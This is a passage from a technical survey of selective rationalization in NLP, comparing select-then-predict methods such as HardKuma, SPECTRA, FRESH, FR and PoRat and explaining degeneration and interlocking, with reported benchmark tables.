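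After training, HardKuma determines whether each word's mask entry is most likely to be 0, 1 or something in between, instead of sampling it. If the answer is in between, the entry is the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy variable, so the mask is not strictly binary. A word with an entry of 0.3 reaches the predictor with its vector scaled to 30%, and only words with an entry of 0 are fully excluded. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero entry as selected, but a list of these words leaves out their mask entries, which the predictor can use.

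In their experiments, HardKuma did better than their rebuilt version of the 2016 score-function model. Its precision on the beer reviews was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, 2 to 9 points higher than the rebuilt model's with equally long rationales. Both models also sorted sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Using about 40% of the text, HardKuma had an accuracy of 45.8% and the rebuilt model 42.2%. A classifier that used the full text had 47.4%.

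### Selecting without sampling

A selector can also avoid random draws altogether. Sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros, divides a total of 1 among the words, and those with a non-zero share form the rationale. Its gradients are exact, but nothing controls how many words receive a share. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, added this control. Their model takes a score sₜ for each word from the selector and finds the mask that solves

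maximise Σ sₜzₜ + r Σ zₜzₜ₊₁ − ½ Σ zₜ², with every zₜ between 0 and 1 and Σ zₜ at most B.

The term with r favours keeping neighbouring words together, and B is a hard limit on length. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, so backpropagation can pass through it. For three words with scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, a limit of one word and r = 0, the solution is 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which again lets words through at partial strength. If all the scores are ten times larger, the solution becomes 1, 0 and 0. Guerreiro and Martins use this effect after training, dividing the scores by 0.001 to get a nearly binary mask.

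### How the methods compare

| Method | Gradient | Noise from sampling | Control of length | Mask after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | Unbiased | High | Price per word | Binary |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Biased | Lower, depends on temperature | Penalty around a target | Binary |
| L2X | Unbiased for the soft mask only | Lower, depends on temperature | At most k words | Binary |
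| HardKuma | Unbiased for its own partly soft masks | Lower | Expected share near a target | 0, 1 or in between |
| SPECTRA | Exact for its own soft masks | None | Hard limit | Nearly binary |

Guerreiro and Martins ran several of these methods with the same kind of recurrent network and used five random seeds for each. The table below gives mean scores, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The SST and hotel columns show the predictor's F1 on two-class versions of these tasks, and the last column shows token-level F1 between the rationales and the human annotations for beer appearance.

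| Method | SST | Hotel location | Overlap with annotations, beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| Score function with baseline | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
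| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |
| Full text | 0.83 (0.82–0.83) | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) | – |

Reducing gradient noise did not reliably improve the model. The baseline, a running average of past losses, helped slightly on SST but hurt on the hotel reviews, where the worst run did about as well as always giving the same answer. Gumbel-softmax did better than the score function on the hotel reviews but worse on SST. The methods without sampling were the most consistent, though sparsemax gave no control over rationale length. SPECTRA took 600 seconds per pass through the IMDB training data, compared with 120 for the others.

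HardKuma's results can depend heavily on the random seed. The overlap between its rationales and the beer annotations ranged from zero, in a run that selected no words, to 0.90, far above SPECTRA's best run. The length constraint did not prevent the empty rationales, and Guerreiro and Martins had to tune it carefully for each dataset.

The comparison isn't a clean test of the gradient estimators, because the table's figures for the score-function and Gumbel-softmax models also depend on a rule applied after training. These models tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins replaced the models' selections with a fixed number of top-scoring words. The rule picks scattered words, which match annotations of whole sentences poorly. When it picked one unbroken stretch instead, the overlap on beer rose to 0.35 for the score function and 0.42 for Gumbel-softmax, while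 F1 on SST fell to 0.71 and 0.67, respectively.

### Learning from a larger model's selections

All these methods train the selector on a signal that has passed through the predictor, which is still learning. Dai and Goebel found that this affects small networks most. They classified CIFAR-10 images with vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and process them like tokens. Restricting the predictor to about 15% of the patches lowered accuracy by 2 points for the largest ViT, 9 for the middle one and 17 for the smallest.

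Their method, REKD, first trains a large select-then-predict model, the teacher, and then has a smaller one, the student, imitate it. The student's usual loss, L_RE, is the cross-entropy plus the squared distance from the target length. REKD adds two terms based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match:

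L_rationale = Σ KL(teacher's keep/drop distribution ‖ student's), summed over tokens,

L_prediction = KL(teacher's label distribution ‖ student's),

L = α L_RE + (1 − α)(λ_R L_rationale + τ² L_prediction).

The keep/drop distributions are the Gumbel-softmax values before rounding. If the teacher gives a word 0.9 for "keep" and the student gives it 0.5, that word adds 0.37 to the rationale term. The same temperature τ softens both the selections and the label probabilities. It falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student is trained first to match soft probabilities from the teacher and later to match ones that are nearly 0 or 1. The factor τ² offsets the smaller gradients that a high temperature causes in the label term. Dai and Goebel set α to 0.3 and λ_R to 0.5.

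The text models used BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text and available in several sizes. They classified IMDB reviews of up to 256 tokens as positive or negative, with a target of selecting 10% of the tokens. For images, the target was 15% of the patches, and the CIFAR-100 pictures fell into 20 broad classes. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

| Task | Network | Full input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
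|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| IMDB | BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Base (teacher) | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Base (teacher) | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

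The gains are large on images and modest on film reviews, where a tenth of the tokens was already almost enough. On IMDB, the students beat classifiers of the same size that read the whole review. But those classifiers were trained without a teacher, so the result doesn't show that reading less text helps.

Further tests on CIFAR-10 showed that the improvement came from the teacher's selections. ViT Small reached 96.7% accuracy when it imitated only the selections, which was nearly the full gain. When it imitated only the predictions, it reached 70.2%, below the 88.9% it reached with no teacher. A student that learned from another model of its own size and type reached 91.1%, so an easier training signal explains some of the benefit, but the quality of the teacher's selections explains most of it.

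The rationale term compares the selector's soft values directly with the teacher's, so its gradient doesn't have to pass through a rounded mask or the predictor. When Dai and Goebel dropped the student's own loss by setting α to 0, ViT Small still reached 96.7% and ViT Tiny 92.8%. However, the teacher still has to learn its selections in the usual way, with straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

Dai and Goebel judged rationales only by prediction accuracy at a given rationale length, not by overlap with human annotations. They acknowledge that a selector and a predictor can develop a covert code, and argue that imitating a teacher leaves the student less freedom to invent one. This helps only if the teacher's rationales are sound, since a student that copies them will also copy any code they contain.

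## How joint training settles on meaningless rationales

In cooperative training, the predictor learns only from the words that the selector keeps, and the selector learns only from how well the predictor does with them. Early in training the selector's choices are close to random, but the predictor starts fitting them anyway. If the predictor finds a way to distinguish the classes using a poor selection, the loss falls, and training makes that selection more likely.

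This loop can cause degeneration, in which the selector and predictor together predict accurately from tokens that mean nothing to a reader, such as punctuation. It can also cause interlocking, in which they stay with a poor selection because the predictor has adapted to it, even though a better selection would lower the loss. Many papers call both problems degeneration, but they need different remedies. Better optimization could find the selection that an interlocked pair has missed, but it will not remove degeneration, because a degenerate solution can already have the lowest possible loss.

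### Accurate predictions from commas and colour words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates degeneration with a two-class task in which the full text always determines the label. The selector keeps only the first word of a text if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor can then get the label from the word's position, whatever the word is. This rationale is very short and perfectly sufficient, but the real evidence is among the words the selector dropped. This only requires a selector powerful enough to work out the label from the full text by itself. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a version in which the selector keeps one comma for one class and one full stop for the other.

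Real training produces messier codes. When *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* applied the 2016 design to passages about a beer's appearance, the selector tended to keep colour words. It kept "dark-brown/black color" from one positive review and dropped "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to mark positive reviews and others to mark negative ones. The code also worked poorly on new reviews, with an accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that saw the full text. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a more extreme case. The 2016 design kept only a hyphen from a review complaining that "stale cereal grains dominate" the smell, but still predicted "negative" correctly.

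*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its sentence selector degenerated in most cases, usually into a code based on position. After training each model, it divided every document into ten equal stretches and compared where the rationales for the two classes fell. It rejected the model if the classes differed by more than 20% in any stretch. This check catches positional codes but would miss a code made of colour words.

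Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how often rationales fail completely. They counted a test review as a failure if the prediction was correct, the rationale contained at most 20% of the words people had marked, and at least 40% of the rationale was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. With BERT as both selector and predictor, the 2016 design failed on 31% of reviews about smell. The 40% threshold is easy to meet because ordinary prose contains many such words. At 50%, the failure rate was 12%.

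### Why a better choice can first raise the loss

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains interlocking with a two-sentence text, from which the selector keeps one sentence. Suppose the task is to predict the palate rating, and the sentences are "Mouthfeel is thick and chewy" and "Pours a dark brown". These sentences are invented, but the losses come from the paper.

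| | Predictor fitted to the mouthfeel sentence | Predictor fitted to the colour sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the mouthfeel sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps the colour sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But suppose that early in training the selector happens to keep the colour sentence and the predictor fits it, for a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can lower the loss by changing alone.

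Changing gradually does not help either. Let π be the probability that the selector keeps the mouthfeel sentence. The expected losses with the two predictors are

fitted to mouthfeel: 1 × π + 20 × (1 − π) = 20 − 19π,

fitted to colour: 10 × π + 2 × (1 − π) = 2 + 8π.

| π | Fitted to mouthfeel | Fitted to colour | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 15.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 6 |
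| 0.67 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Even if training could switch instantly to the better predictor, the loss would rise from 2 to 7.3 before falling to 1. For any π below two thirds, gradient descent leads back to the colour sentence.

The paper proves a general version of this. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. With the best predictor at each point, the loss is the lowest of many such lines, so it is concave, meaning it never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. A concave curve has its lowest points at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at the wrong end.

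Concavity alone does not guarantee a trap. If the predictor handled both sentences well, with a loss of 1 on one and 2 on the other, the expected loss would be 2 − π, which falls steadily as the selector improves. The barrier exists because the predictor does badly on text it has rarely seen. Many remedies therefore give the predictor some information about the whole text.

Joint training is more likely to settle on a meaningless rationale when the predictor learns faster than the selector. Liu and colleagues tried different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, for the two parts of the 2016 design and got the best rationales when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, point out that the mask may stay the same over many small updates to the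 selector, while the predictor fits that mask more closely with every update.

Ordinary training also shows signs of interlocking. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, when the 2016 design was learning to predict smell or palate, it chose sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews for the first seven passes through the training data. The paper reports no severe case of this for appearance, where its remedy for interlocking made almost no difference.

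### Penalizing evidence left outside the rationale

In a degenerate solution, the unselected words still contain the evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a second predictor, which tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The selector receives a penalty unless this predictor does clearly worse than the main one:

penalty = max(0, L_rationale − L_leftover + h).

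The two L terms are the predictors' losses, and h is the required gap. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector signals the label by selecting a comma. Both predictors might then have a loss of 0.2, giving a penalty of 0.5. If the selector instead selects the real evidence and the loss on the leftover text rises to 0.9, the penalty is zero.

The paper also tried to improve accuracy by giving the selector a label guessed by a separate classifier that reads the full text. Used alone, this change makes a code easier to form, because the selector only has to pass on the guess. The table shows the results of both changes, in percent. The last column comes from a separate task on passages about appearance only, where a high value means the selector left much of the evidence unselected.

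| Version | Accuracy, 10% of words kept | Precision, 10% kept | Recall, 20% kept | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| With leftover predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 73.2 |
| With guessed label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 85.8 |
| With both | 86.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 | 73.6 |

Using the guessed label raised accuracy almost to the full-text level of 87.6%, but it made the rationales much worse. The leftover words were more informative than those left after a random selection, which gave 83.1% accuracy. Adding the leftover predictor undid most of this decline. Two people shown only the leftover words said they could not tell the sentiment in 54% of cases with the full method and 43.5% with the 2016 design.

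With the leftover predictor, a code that omits the evidence has a higher total loss than a rationale that includes it, and the paper proves that rationales meeting its conditions for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness are optimal. The proof does not show that training will find these rationales, and joint training can still settle on worse ones. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports that adding the leftover predictor changed the F1 overlap with human annotations from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance, from 65.9 to 66.7 for smell and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate.

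*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* uses competing selectors instead. One picks evidence for a class from texts that belong to it, and another tries to find matching evidence in texts that do not. The second selector can easily match a comma, so a comma is a poor choice for the first. The paper concludes that its method cannot degenerate. With about 10% of the words selected, its rationales had an F1 3 to 4 points higher than the 2016 design's on appearance and palate, but on smell their F1 was 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the 2016 design.

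### Giving the predictor information about the full text

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes A2R, short for "attention-to-rationale". Its selector gives each sentence or word an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. One predictor sees the whole text, weighted by attention, and a second sees only the parts with the highest weights. Training minimizes two losses:

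for the selector and the attention predictor: L_attention + λ × JS,

for the rationale predictor: L_rationale + λ × JS.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictors' outputs differ, and λ is its weight. After training, only the rationale predictor is used.

The attention predictor can learn from every sentence that has some weight, so it is less likely to fit one sentence and neglect the others. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the minimum can give more weight to the less informative sentence, so attention alone is not enough. The JS term pushes the solution towards one that also works with a strict selection. A2R thus changes the loss used to train the selector, although the proof covers only the attention part. F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0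 to 58.0 for palate, and stayed at about 73 for appearance.

FR ("folded rationalization") is simpler. Liu and colleagues had the selector and predictor share one recurrent network, with a separate output layer for each. The shared network processes the full text when selecting and the rationale when predicting, so both tasks shape its weights. They prove that a perfectly trained FR model gives the same prediction for all rationales made up only of uninformative tokens, so such rationales cannot separate the classes. They acknowledge that real models are not trained this perfectly. Compared with the 2016 design, FR raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance, from 58.1 to 73.4 for smell and from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate. It still made mistakes, such as selecting praise for friendly staff as evidence that a hotel was clean.

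Other methods use a guide, an extra model with access to the full text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on full texts and then froze it, so it could not adapt to a code that the selector developed later. Hu and Yu's *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (2024) introduced G-RAT, whose guide is an attention-based model that learns alongside the selector and the predictor. The guide gives the predictor information from the full text and gives the selector importance scores for tokens. G-RAT's F1 on beer reviews was 84.0 for appearance, 76.6 for smell and 65.2 for palate, better than FR on the first two aspects but not the third.

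Guides add a term to the training loss, so a code that works for the predictor may no longer be the best solution, depending on the term's weight and the guide's quality. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that some methods that use full-text information cannot guarantee that they prevent degeneration. They also note that researchers had studied the origin of degeneration much less than its remedies.

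### Changing how the pair learns

Some methods keep the shared loss but try to stop the predictor from fitting poor selections too early. Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed one called DR in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, which gives the predictor a lower learning rate than the selector. They connect this to Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how sharply a model's output can change when its input changes. A predictor with a strict limit cannot easily give opposite labels to two nearly identical rationales, such as a comma and a full stop.

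MGR, from the same research group, trains several selectors with one predictor. Ruggeri and Signorelli explain that the selectors start with different choices, so the predictor is less likely to adapt to a single poor one. The selectors eventually converge on the same mask, and only the first is kept. Adding random noise to the rationale serves a similar purpose, because the predictor then trains on slightly different versions of each selection.

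These methods make interlocking less likely but don't rule it out. In the two-sentence example, changing the learning rates doesn't change the four losses. If several selectors all settle on the colour sentence, they are as stuck as a single selector would be.

PoRat, introduced by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, changes the order of updates. The paper argues that once the predictor has adapted to a poor selection, no alternative looks better to the selector, so its gradient shrinks to almost zero and it stops exploring. At set intervals, PoRat interrupts normal training with three steps:

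1. Freeze the selector and update the predictor.
2. Freeze the predictor and update the selector.
3. Update both together.

Zhao and colleagues present a proof that freezing each part in turn, as PoRat does, lets the selector and predictor escape a poor equilibrium. The two-sentence example shows a problem with that claim. While the selector is frozen on the colour sentence, the predictor keeps fitting it, and while the predictor is frozen, the colour sentence still gives the selector the lowest loss. At such an equilibrium neither part can improve alone, so updating one at a time cannot escape it. PoRat may still help by changing the path of training, and in experiments it raised F1 over DR by 2.2 points for appearance, 0.8 for smell and 3.0 for palate.

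### Searching for a selector without gradients

Ruggeri and Signorelli went further and stopped training the selector and predictor together. Their method, GenSPP, uses a genetic algorithm to search for the selector's weights. Each candidate in the population is a complete set of these weights. To score a candidate, GenSPP freezes the selector, trains a predictor from scratch on its rationales, and measures the predictor's accuracy and how short and unbroken the rationales are. It then picks pairs of parents at random, favoring higher scores, and creates new candidates by swapping blocks of weights between them and adding random noise. The next generation consists of the best candidates and a random draw from the rest, weighted by score.

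The goal is

minimize Ω(m), subject to L(best predictor for this selector) ≤ l + ε,

where Ω is the penalty on length and breaks, l is the loss of a predictor that sees the full text, and ε is a small tolerance.

In the two-sentence example, GenSPP would compare a loss of 1 with a loss of 2. The losses of 10 and 20 would not occur, because GenSPP never applies a predictor trained on one sentence to the other. This removes interlocking, although the search may still miss the best selector.

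The goal can still lead to degeneration, because it favours the shortest rationale that supports accurate predictions, and a code can be very short. Results on an artificial dataset suggest that this happens. Ruggeri and Signorelli generated strings of 20 random letters, each containing one of three sequences, "aba", "baa" or "abc", which determined its class. They intended a model to need all three letters of the sequence. GenSPP kept only 2.3 letters on average, yet its classification F1 was 99.0. FR, MGR and G-RAT kept about three letters and classified at least as well, but their overlap with the correct letters was only 50 to 54, compared with 76 for GenSPP. All four models seem to have encoded part of the label in their choice of letters.

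On HateXplain, the collection of social media posts, GenSPP learned to keep no words from posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as an advantage over methods that aim for a fixed rationale length, which makes some sense because such posts contain no hateful words to select. But an empty rationale contains no evidence, so the predictor can only be using the fact that the selector kept nothing.

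GenSPP is also slow because it trains a predictor for every candidate. A run on HateXplain took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other methods, even though the posts had at most 30 tokens and the networks were small.

### The skewed-pretraining test

To compare remedies, researchers deliberately start training from a bad position. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* introduced a setup that induces interlocking by first training the predictor for 10, 15 or 20 passes on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. Normal joint training then begins, with smell or palate as the target. The first sentence contains the marked evidence in only 0.5% of test reviews for smell and 0.2% for palate, so a model that keeps choosing that sentence has an F1 near zero.

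The table gives rationale F1 without skewed pretraining and after each amount of it.

| Method | Smell: none | 10 | 15 | 20 | Palate: none | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 65.9 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 11.0 | 51.0 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| A2R | 70.0 | 69.2 | 51.7 | 46.3 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 0.6 |
| FR | 73.4 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 57.7 | 54.5 | 52.9 |
| DR | 77.2 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
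| PoRat | 78.0 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

After 20 passes on palate, the 2016 design chose the first sentence in every test review but still predicted 75.6% of the labels correctly. A2R also failed in this setting, as did a version guided only by attention, even though that version should not interlock in theory. The paper's tentative explanation is that the pretrained predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from.

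The figures for the 2016 design and A2R come from models that select whole sentences, while the other three select words, so small differences between the two groups mean little. But DR and PoRat clearly recover. Neither removes the trap in theory, so making a trap easier to escape can be enough in practice. However, the test covers only one kind of bad start.

A second test in the same paper adds a misleading clue to the data. It starts each review with a comma or full stop that matches the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The mark predicts the label less well than the real evidence does, but it is easier to learn. As the mark became more reliable, the 2016 design's F1 for smell fell from 63.4 to 52.3 and then to 3.4, while A2R's fell from 69.0 to 60.5 and then to 53.2.

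Liu and colleagues designed a test that induces degeneration by starting with a bad selector. They first trained the selector to keep the first token of a review for one label and drop it for the other, then paired it with an untrained predictor. With the strongest pretraining, the selector's choice to keep or drop the token matched the label about 76% of the time. After joint training, the 2016 design predicted palate with 87.6% accuracy, but its rationales had an F1 of 8.8, compared with 65.5 after a normal start. FR's F1 fell from 67.0 to 51.0.

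Ruggeri and Signorelli repeated this test on HateXplain, with ten passes of pretraining for the selector.

| Method | Rationale F1, normal start | Rationale F1, skewed selector |
|---|---|---|
| FR | 31.2 | 7.2 |
| MGR | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| G-RAT | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GenSPP | 42.6 | 42.8 |

FR lost most of its F1 here, despite the proof that uninformative tokens cannot separate the classes in an ideal FR model. G-RAT's F1 fell much less. GenSPP's test was easier, because only one candidate in its starting population was skewed and the rest were random. It also had 150 generations to recover. After 100 generations, its F1 was 39.9.

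All these stress tests used small recurrent networks, and the remedies work less well with pretrained transformers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a one-layer recurrent network with BERT on reviews about smell, F1 fell from 41.8 to 32.0 for the 2016 design, from 50.2 to 39.5 for FR and from 52.9 to 38.4 for G-RAT. They attribute this to the similarity of token vectors in a transformer's last layer, where each vector includes information from the rest of the text. A selector using these vectors cannot easily distinguish evidence from punctuation. Their method, PLMR, uses the earlier layers of a pretrained model as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. It also removes irrelevant tokens before the selection and uses the full text to guide the predictor during training. They report F1 scores up to 17% higher than those of earlier methods that used pretrained models.

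## Training the selector and the predictor separately

Jain and colleagues avoided interlocking by training the selector and the predictor one after the other. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains an ordinary classifier on full texts, uses it to pick out words, and then trains a second classifier on those words alone.

### From importance scores to a new training set

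FRESH uses the first classifier, the support model, only to give every token an importance score. With BERT, Jain and colleagues tried scores based on gradients and scores based on the attention to each token from a marker at the start of the text. BERT uses this marker's vector for classification. The scores need not faithfully explain the support model. Poor scores may lead FRESH to select poor words, but the predictor still receives only the selected words.

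A simple rule turns the scores into a mask. Take the invented review "Great cast but the plot is a mess", with a limit of two words:

| Great | cast | but | the | plot | is | a | mess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Top-k selection keeps the highest-scoring words wherever they appear, which in this example are "Great" and "mess". Contiguous selection keeps the unbroken stretch with the highest total score, which is "a mess" with 0.40. The predictor therefore receives both the praise and the complaint under top-k selection, but only the complaint under contiguous selection.

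| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Support model | Full texts and labels | A score for every token |
| Selection rule | Scores and a length k | A mask, and so a snippet |
| Extractor (optional) | Full texts, with the masks as targets | A mask predicted from the text |
| Predictor | Snippets and labels | A label |

The snippets are extracted before the predictor's training starts, so the predictor trains on fixed text and no gradient reaches the selector. FRESH therefore needs no gradient estimator. It also needs no penalty weights for length, because the researcher sets k directly. The optional extractor did not improve results when it learned only from these masks, but it lets researchers add human annotations to the training.

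### Accuracy and stability

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets. They set k to the average length of human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10%, for three datasets, and to 20% for the other two, SST and the news collection AGNews. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with the lowest and highest results across random seeds in brackets. All rationales use top-k selection.

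| Model | SST (20% kept) | AGNews (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movies (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |
| FRESH, gradients | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |
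| 2016 design | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |

FRESH scores close to the full-text classifier on film reviews but at least 9 points below it on SST, whose sentences average 17 tokens. Its clearest advantage is that its results vary less between runs. On SST, the best run of the 2016 design beat every run of FRESH, but the worst run of that design scored 0.47. HardKuma had lower averages than FRESH on the four datasets for which Jain and colleagues report its results, and its AGNews runs ranged from 0.19 to 0.80.

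The comparison somewhat disadvantages the jointly trained models. Jain and colleagues rebuilt them with BERT, which often makes joint training worse, and fine-tuned only BERT's top two layers. The rebuilt models tended to select everything or nothing, so the researchers cut their selections to length k at test time. As a result, the predictors received snippets unlike those they had trained on. The 2016 design did benefit from a search over 20 settings of its penalty weights, which FRESH did not need.

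### Can people classify the snippets?

Jain and colleagues also had people act as the predictor. For 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, three crowd workers saw only a snippet, chose a label and rated the snippet's readability from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures use the majority answer.

| Source of snippet | Movies: accuracy | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
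| Human annotators | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| 2016 design, contiguous | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
| FRESH, top-k | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

People found contiguous snippets easier to read. But a random stretch covering 30% of a film review was enough for 84% accuracy, and FRESH improved on that only modestly. On MultiRC, FRESH beat random stretches by four questions out of 100, too few to show that it found the relevant sentences.

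### What separation removes and what it leaves

Separate training removes interlocking. In the earlier example of the mouthfeel and colour sentences, the predictor cannot reinforce the selector's choice of the colour sentence or correct a bad selection, because the selection is already fixed. If the support model scores the colour sentence higher, the predictor has to predict from that sentence alone.

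Training also doesn't push the support model to develop a code, since nothing in that training depends on the predictor. However, the support model learns from the labels and reads the whole text, so its scores can depend on its own prediction. Gradient scores often do so directly, because they measure each word's effect on the class that the model predicts. In the review above, the support model may weigh "Great" against "mess" and predict "negative". Under contiguous selection, the predictor then receives "a mess" and will almost certainly predict "negative" too. The snippet shows what the predictor read, but not how the support model weighed the praise against the complaint.

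Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a selector that determines the outcome this way a "dominant selector". They predicted FRESH's decisions from its masks alone with better-than-chance accuracy. Because the predictor trains on the support model's selections, it can learn any regularity in them, including unintended ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily show why it selected a particular rationale.

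### Scoring each sentence on its own

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, instead used one BERT network both to select and to predict, but ran it on each sentence separately, together with the claim or question. They also included an extra candidate containing only the claim or question.

For candidate i, the network gives every label a score. The highest of these is the candidate's confidence cᵢ, and the cross-entropy against the true label is its loss lᵢ. Training minimizes

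Σ wᵢlᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ).

Suppose two sentences have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. If the network's confidence in both is equal, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the weighted total is 1.05. If its confidence in the first is higher by 2, at a temperature τ of 1, that sentence's weight rises to 0.88 and the total falls to 0.33. The network therefore learns to assign higher confidence to sentences that lead to the right label, even though no human has marked them. After training, it uses the prediction from the candidate with the highest confidence.

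The network never reads the full text at once, so the selector cannot pass on a decision based on it. The label is what the network would predict from the chosen sentence alone. The other sentences affect only which sentence is chosen, and they were passed over because the network was less confident in its predictions from them.

The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, in percent. The last column measures overlap with the sentences that people marked.

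| Dataset | Full-text BERT, F1 | Single sentence, F1 | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 79.7 ± 4.3 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 ± 1.3 | 65.2 ± 3.5 | 21.4 ± 15.1 |
| Movies | 90.1 ± 0.3 | 53.3 ± 14.1 | 40.4 ± 10.1 |

On FEVER, one sentence is usually enough to check a claim, but film reviews contain evidence for both labels. One negative review praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". Training labels all of these sentences "negative", so the network must either classify praise as negative or become less confident when classifying it. On the development data, it correctly identified 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones.

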